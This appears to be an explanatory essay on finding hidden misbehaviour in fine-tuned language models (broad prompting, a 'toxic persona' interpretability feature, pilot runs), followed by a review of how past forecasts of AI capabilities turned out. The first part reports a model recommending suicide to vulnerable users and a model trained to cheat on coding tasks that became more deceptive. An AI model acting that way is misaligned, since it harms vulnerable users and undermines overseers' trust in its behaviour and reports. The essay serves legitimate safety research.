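The most direct way to find unlisted behaviours is to ask a model many varied questions and have another model flag anything strange. This sometimes works. When Wang and colleagues tried their 44 prompts for detecting emergent misalignment on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, they discovered that the model sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users without being asked, which nobody at OpenAI had known.

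A narrow trigger takes far more prompts to find. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 touches on the subject that triggers a behaviour. A test with 44 random prompts has a 0.4 per cent chance of including one, and testers would need about 30,000 prompts to raise the chance to 95 per cent. If the model misbehaves on only a quarter of the relevant prompts, they would need about 120,000. Grading that many responses is practical only with a program, and Gupta and colleagues' results show how much the choice of grader matters.

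Testers can also estimate how much they are still missing. Suppose they sort 500 harmful answers into kinds, and 20 of the kinds occur only once. The chance that the next harmful answer will be of a new kind is then about 20/500, or 4 per cent, by a method that the statistician I. J. Good developed from Turing's work. The estimate applies only if the new prompts come from the same source as the old ones, so it does not cover subjects the testers never raise.

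### Looking inside the model

Wang and colleagues also looked for signs of misalignment in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into features, of which only a few are active at a time. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then strengthened or weakened each one to see whether the model's answers changed.

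The feature with the strongest effect was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so it was named the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

A further experiment mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, although the model still scored 0 per cent on the misalignment test. The test first detected a problem at 25 per cent bad examples for health advice and 75 per cent for code, so monitoring the feature would have given an earlier warning.

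The feature may also reveal behaviours it was not chosen for. Wang and colleagues trained another model to cheat on programming tasks. It scored 0 per cent on the same misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature was more active, and the model had become more deceptive on other tests.

They acknowledge that this was an easy case, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that brought it out, and compared the model before and after a short period of training. When they looked only at activity on the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts, the important features were still among the 100 whose activity had risen most. But they did not show that someone who had never heard of emergent misalignment could tell which of the 100 to worry about.

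Watching only for features whose activity rises could also miss part of the change. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features became less active in the misaligned models, and that restoring their activity improved the models' behaviour. Evans thinks that developers cannot reliably tell with current methods whether a network is misaligned from its internals alone, so they still need to test its behaviour.

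### Small pilot runs

Before a large fine-tuning run, a developer can try the data on a smaller model and look for unexpected changes. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while remaining coherent. A pilot run with that training data could have exposed the problem with little compute.

A pilot on a small model might have been falsely reassuring about the original insecure code. Evans reports that weaker models showed much less misalignment after training on it, and suggests that they may not have understood why hidden flaws would harm the user. If so, models may become more prone to this kind of unexpected behaviour as they become more capable, and tests on small models will understate the risk.

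A developer may not need a pilot to tell which questions are most likely to get misaligned answers after fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found signs that a model's internal activity on test prompts before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, though someone still has to choose the prompts.

Running the pilot on a copy of the full-sized model avoids the problem of size, but the pilot also has to use the same training method as the full run. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, a pilot that used LoRA to save money could have shown a preference that full fine-tuning would not have passed on. A LoRA pilot at rank 2 would not have shown the preference for wolves that appeared at rank 32.

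## How past forecasts of AI capabilities turned out

Since 2021 several groups have collected forecasts of what AI models would be able to do by particular dates, many of which have now passed. Most concern the best score any model will reach by a given date. This is harder to predict than the result of one planned training run, because the forecaster also has to guess what companies will build and when they will release it.

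### How to score a forecast

The Brier score also works for questions with a yes-or-no answer, where it is usually written as

(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The rule rewards honesty. Forecasters who believe that the probability is q but state p can expect a score of

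q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The slope of this expression with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest when p equals q.

A forecasting score means little by itself because it depends on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI superforecasters are here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. Comparing forecasters on the same questions is fairer. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) did this with 464 questions from Metaculus, a website where people post and update forecasts. The best language models had better Brier scores than the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters.

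Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. The size and direction of their errors also matter, because anyone who knows that a group usually underestimates the speed of progress, and by how much, can adjust for it.

Past forecasts can be judged fairly only if they were written down in advance, since people misremember what they expected. The State of AI Report, a yearly review, fixes the wording of its predictions beforehand and grades them itself. Of 16 predictions about research, nine came true and two came partly true. Many of its misses were errors of timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but this took longer than a year to happen.

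### Mathematics arrived early

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
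| MMLU, multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2, recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs altered to fool the network | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent ranges. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the errors independent, the chance of at least two misses in four would have been

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.05

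Four questions are too few to show whether the forecasters were badly calibrated, but their error on MATH was large. The best score was 6.9 per cent when they answered, and they did not expect 52 per cent until 2025. Steinhardt found that forecast surprisingly high.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The prizes were only about $20 per person per question, and the website limited how wide a range people could give. But he had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the MATH score for 2026 with no such limit, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. The miss looked somewhat worse because the 50.3 per cent result happened to come out on the day of the deadline.

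A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested a better explanation, recalling that the only MATH results at the time of the forecasts came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that those results didn't use step-by-step reasoning or the most common of several answers. When researchers have tried so few methods, a low score is weak evidence that the next method will also fail.

*AI forecasting two years in* describes Steinhardt's own forecasts, which he registered in 2022 for the following year. This time the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither was a surprise.

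Another large contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, began in 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists and superforecasters (people with very good records on earlier forecasting questions). In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' views on existential threats closer together.

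AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3 per cent and specialists 8.6 per cent. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

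Both groups also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. Across the four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent. Better language models raised all four results, so the forecasters made closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities, which gives about one in 32,000, therefore greatly exaggerates their failure.

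The same people were too optimistic about other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Over all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and continuing the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

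A more recent mathematical result shows how a distant deadline can hide an error in timing. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports an expert panel's forecasts of whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous problems, and most were unsolved at the time. The top quartile of experts put the probability at 81 per cent and the bottom quartile at 30 per cent. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, and that Anthropic had since cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

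If the proof meets the question's terms, the optimists' forecast of an 81 per cent chance by 2040 gets an excellent Brier score of 0.04. But spread evenly over the 15 years to that deadline, the forecast would have given any single year only about a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster can therefore be right that something will happen by a deadline without having expected it nearly so soon.

### One-year forecasts for 2025 and 2026

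Forecasters predicted results on several AI benchmarks more accurately in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey of 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group as a whole was not sceptical about AI progress.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
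|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The FrontierMath forecast was very accurate, but some forecasters had useful late information. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI's new o3 model raised the best score from 2 to 24 per cent, and the organisers added this to the question. On Cybench, some forecasters didn't extend the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores for fear of scrutiny.

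Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. Their median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent every time, but three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' skill.

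Experts underestimated progress in programming. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming-contest problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the experts' median forecasts were 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, the score forecast for the end of 2030.

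The size of this miss is uncertain because the test had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14 per cent would solve five or more about 5 per cent of the time. The question also counted the best result of any model, which made a lucky high score more likely. A reader noted that the four best earlier models had solved only one problem each but had together solved three different ones, so the advance was smaller than the jump from one to five suggests. Even so, the result forecast for 2030 had been reached by early 2026.

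### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The best-known forecast to have overestimated the pace of AI progress so far is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and improves itself far beyond human ability. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

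Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower than predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's audit of February 2026 found that some of the benchmark's tests rejected correct solutions, so the shortfall may partly reflect these faults. AI's speed-up of AI research was also lower than the scenario predicted, mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. By contrast, OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, a little above the scenario's $18 billion.

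The figure of 65 per cent depends on several choices. The group averaged within categories first, because seven of its 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Progress on the length of coding tasks was at 66 per cent of the pace on a published graph that contained an error, but 104 per cent of the pace in the model behind the scenario. The group graded its own predictions. It has also said that the scenario was faster than its members' median forecasts, so progress slower than the scenario doesn't show that those forecasts were too fast.

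A co-author later commented on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading. A single pace for the whole scenario therefore hides large differences and can become outdated within months.

The AI Futures Project's longer-range forecasts moved later, then earlier. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026, the group published another update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows the same reversal, with dates moving later during 2025 and earlier in 2026.

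In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. By 4 September it had moved to February 2033, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. This four-month delay is small compared with the longer trend toward earlier dates. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that expert medians moved from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years.

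No one can tell yet whether any of these revisions was a mistake. A good forecaster's revisions should go in both directions, because anyone who could predict the direction of their next revision should already have made it. Changing direction therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster is careless. But shifts of several years within twelve months suggest that a single median date deserves little confidence.

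In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi says many forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026 after a METR report from inside Anthropic. He argues that the evidence had been available for months. He also warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when it reaches a given level, which would explain some of the shifts in timelines in both directions.

### METR's time horizon

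Many of these forecasts rely on METR's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do a software task that a model completes in half its attempts. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* explains how METR timed the people. METR paid them extra for speed or success, stopped them after eight hours, and took the geometric mean of the successful times.

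METR then gives the models the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of task length. One way to write this is

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. For a success rate of 80 per cent, (t/h)^β must be 1/4, so the 80 per cent horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours has an 80 per cent horizon of only one hour.

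The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on which models the fit includes. The figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last column extends each trend by one year from Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 and has a horizon of 320 minutes.

| Period fitted | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
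| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

Three forecasters who all extend "the trend" can therefore differ by almost a factor of five after one year. The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's earlier set of tasks, the doubling time from 2023 was 165 days. With the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, though the models had not changed.

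The Forecasting Research Institute's panel seems to have expected something close to the slowest trend. When its survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest published 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The experts' figure implies a doubling time of about 216 days.

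On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The result exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. METR had evaluated the model in March, so the experts' starting figure was already out of date when the survey opened.

Other forecasters also expected slower growth than occurred. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecast of the 50 per cent horizon that its author made in mid-January and judged clearly too low by early March. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers tasks that a model must answer without writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted a horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The paper estimates that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released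 in September 2026, had already reached about 15 to 40 minutes.

That estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly all their tasks, and METR has the same problem. Finding h requires tasks on which the model often fails. If the model succeeds on almost everything, the position of the curve depends on a few very long tasks, which are expensive to write and to time with people. METR's chart shows a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR also says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it lacks the capacity to measure every model and may skip some.

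Nobody can properly score a forecast of 40 or 90 hours for late 2026 until METR has longer tasks. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other measures to its model: revenue and how much AI speeds up developers' work.

### A steady index and steep test scores

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score for each model. The best score rose from 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates the growth since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

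Scores on some individual tests rose much more abruptly. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions, the best score rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in early September. This looks like the contrast Ganguli and colleagues described in 2022, in which overall performance is predictable but performance on specific tasks is not.

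Changes to the tests account for some of the rise. Epoch replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of the old Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5 per cent would correspond to about 9 per cent of the sound problems, still far below 97.6 per cent.

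Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles and manages its memory. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with another harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. That 37-point gap is larger than the 32.5 points by which Astra's standard-harness score beat the best model of July, which had scored 30.2 per cent. A forecast therefore has to specify the harness as well as the test.

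A benchmark score can also rise steeply while the models improve steadily. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the ratio of successes to failures went from 1 to 19 to about 41 to 1. If that ratio grew at a constant rate, it doubled about every six weeks, and the score would have climbed from 20 to 80 per cent in about six months.

But the steady index would have been little help in predicting when the rise would come. At recent rates, the index gains about 4 points in three months, and in that time the ratio of successes to failures on Tier 4 would have grown about fourfold. A forecaster who overestimated by 4 points the index value at which models score 50 per cent would have predicted a score of 50 per cent when the true score was 80 per cent.

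The smoothness of Epoch's index is only weak evidence that AI progress is predictable. Combining many benchmarks averages out their separate jumps, and Epoch chooses the scale on which the result looks like a straight line. The figures also change slightly between editions as Epoch refits the scores. Epoch estimates that growth became about 90 per cent faster after April 2024, going from roughly 8 points a year to 15. Extending the earlier trend to September 2026 would have given a forecast about 17 points too low, which is the gap between GPT-5 and Astra.

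At least one forecast of the index was good. In January 2026, when the top score was 154, Planned Obsolescence predicted 169 for the end of the year, almost exactly what the recent growth of 15.5 points a year implied. By September, Astra was within 2 points of this. The forecast may turn out slightly too low, but it did much better than Planned Obsolescence's forecast for the time horizon. Its author also had trouble grading another prediction, that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She first thought that events had clearly refuted it, then found the case more ambiguous.

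### What caused the errors

A wrong forecast can come from a mistaken view of what a given amount of training produces, or from a wrong guess about how companies will train. Let x̂ be the conditions that a forecaster assumed, x the actual conditions, f̂ the forecaster's rule for turning conditions into a score, and f the true relationship. The error is then

f(x) − f̂(x̂) = [f(x) − f̂(x)] + [f̂(x) − f̂(x̂)]

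The first bracket is the error that remains when the forecaster knows the actual conditions. The second is the error from assuming the wrong ones.

The error in the 2025 revenue forecast can be split between an outdated starting figure and underestimated growth. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. Epoch later estimated the correct figure at $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the old figure gives $14.1 billion and tripling the corrected one gives $19.2 billion, but actual revenue was $30.4 billion. For a forecast of tripling, the outdated figure therefore explains about $5 billion of the error, and faster growth explains the other $11 billion.

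Outsiders can rarely tell whether a capabilities forecast was wrong about the training conditions or about their effects, because companies keep most of those conditions secret. The AI Futures Project's best guess, which is very uncertain, is that no company did a substantially larger training run in 2025 than the one for GPT-4.5, released by OpenAI that February. If so, *AI 2027* may have been too fast partly because it assumed more training than took place, rather than because it overestimated what training achieves.

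Forecasting errors that involve new methods are harder to classify. Forecasters in 2021 did not know that researchers would soon make models much better at mathematics by having them reason step by step. That was a change in conditions, but someone who had known about the technique in advance might still have underestimated its effect. The 2021 forecasters' error on the MATH benchmark probably came partly from not knowing what conditions would change and partly from misjudging what models could do under them.

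Release dates add an error unrelated to what a model can learn. The result for Claude Mythos appeared weeks after METR tested it, and OpenAI's pause in training in August 2026 shows that a company can also delay a model for safety reasons. Forecasts for a single training run avoid most of these problems. When OpenAI predicted GPT-4's programming scores, it knew how much computation it would use and had chosen the methods, so its error on the easiest problems is better evidence of the formula's limits.

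Panels could collect similar evidence by asking forecasters to predict both the best score on a certain date and the score of a model trained with a stated amount of computation and tested with a stated harness. If only the second forecast turned out accurate, the forecasters understood the models better than they understood the companies' plans. Scoring the second forecast would require companies to disclose how much computation they had used, at least to the people running the panel.
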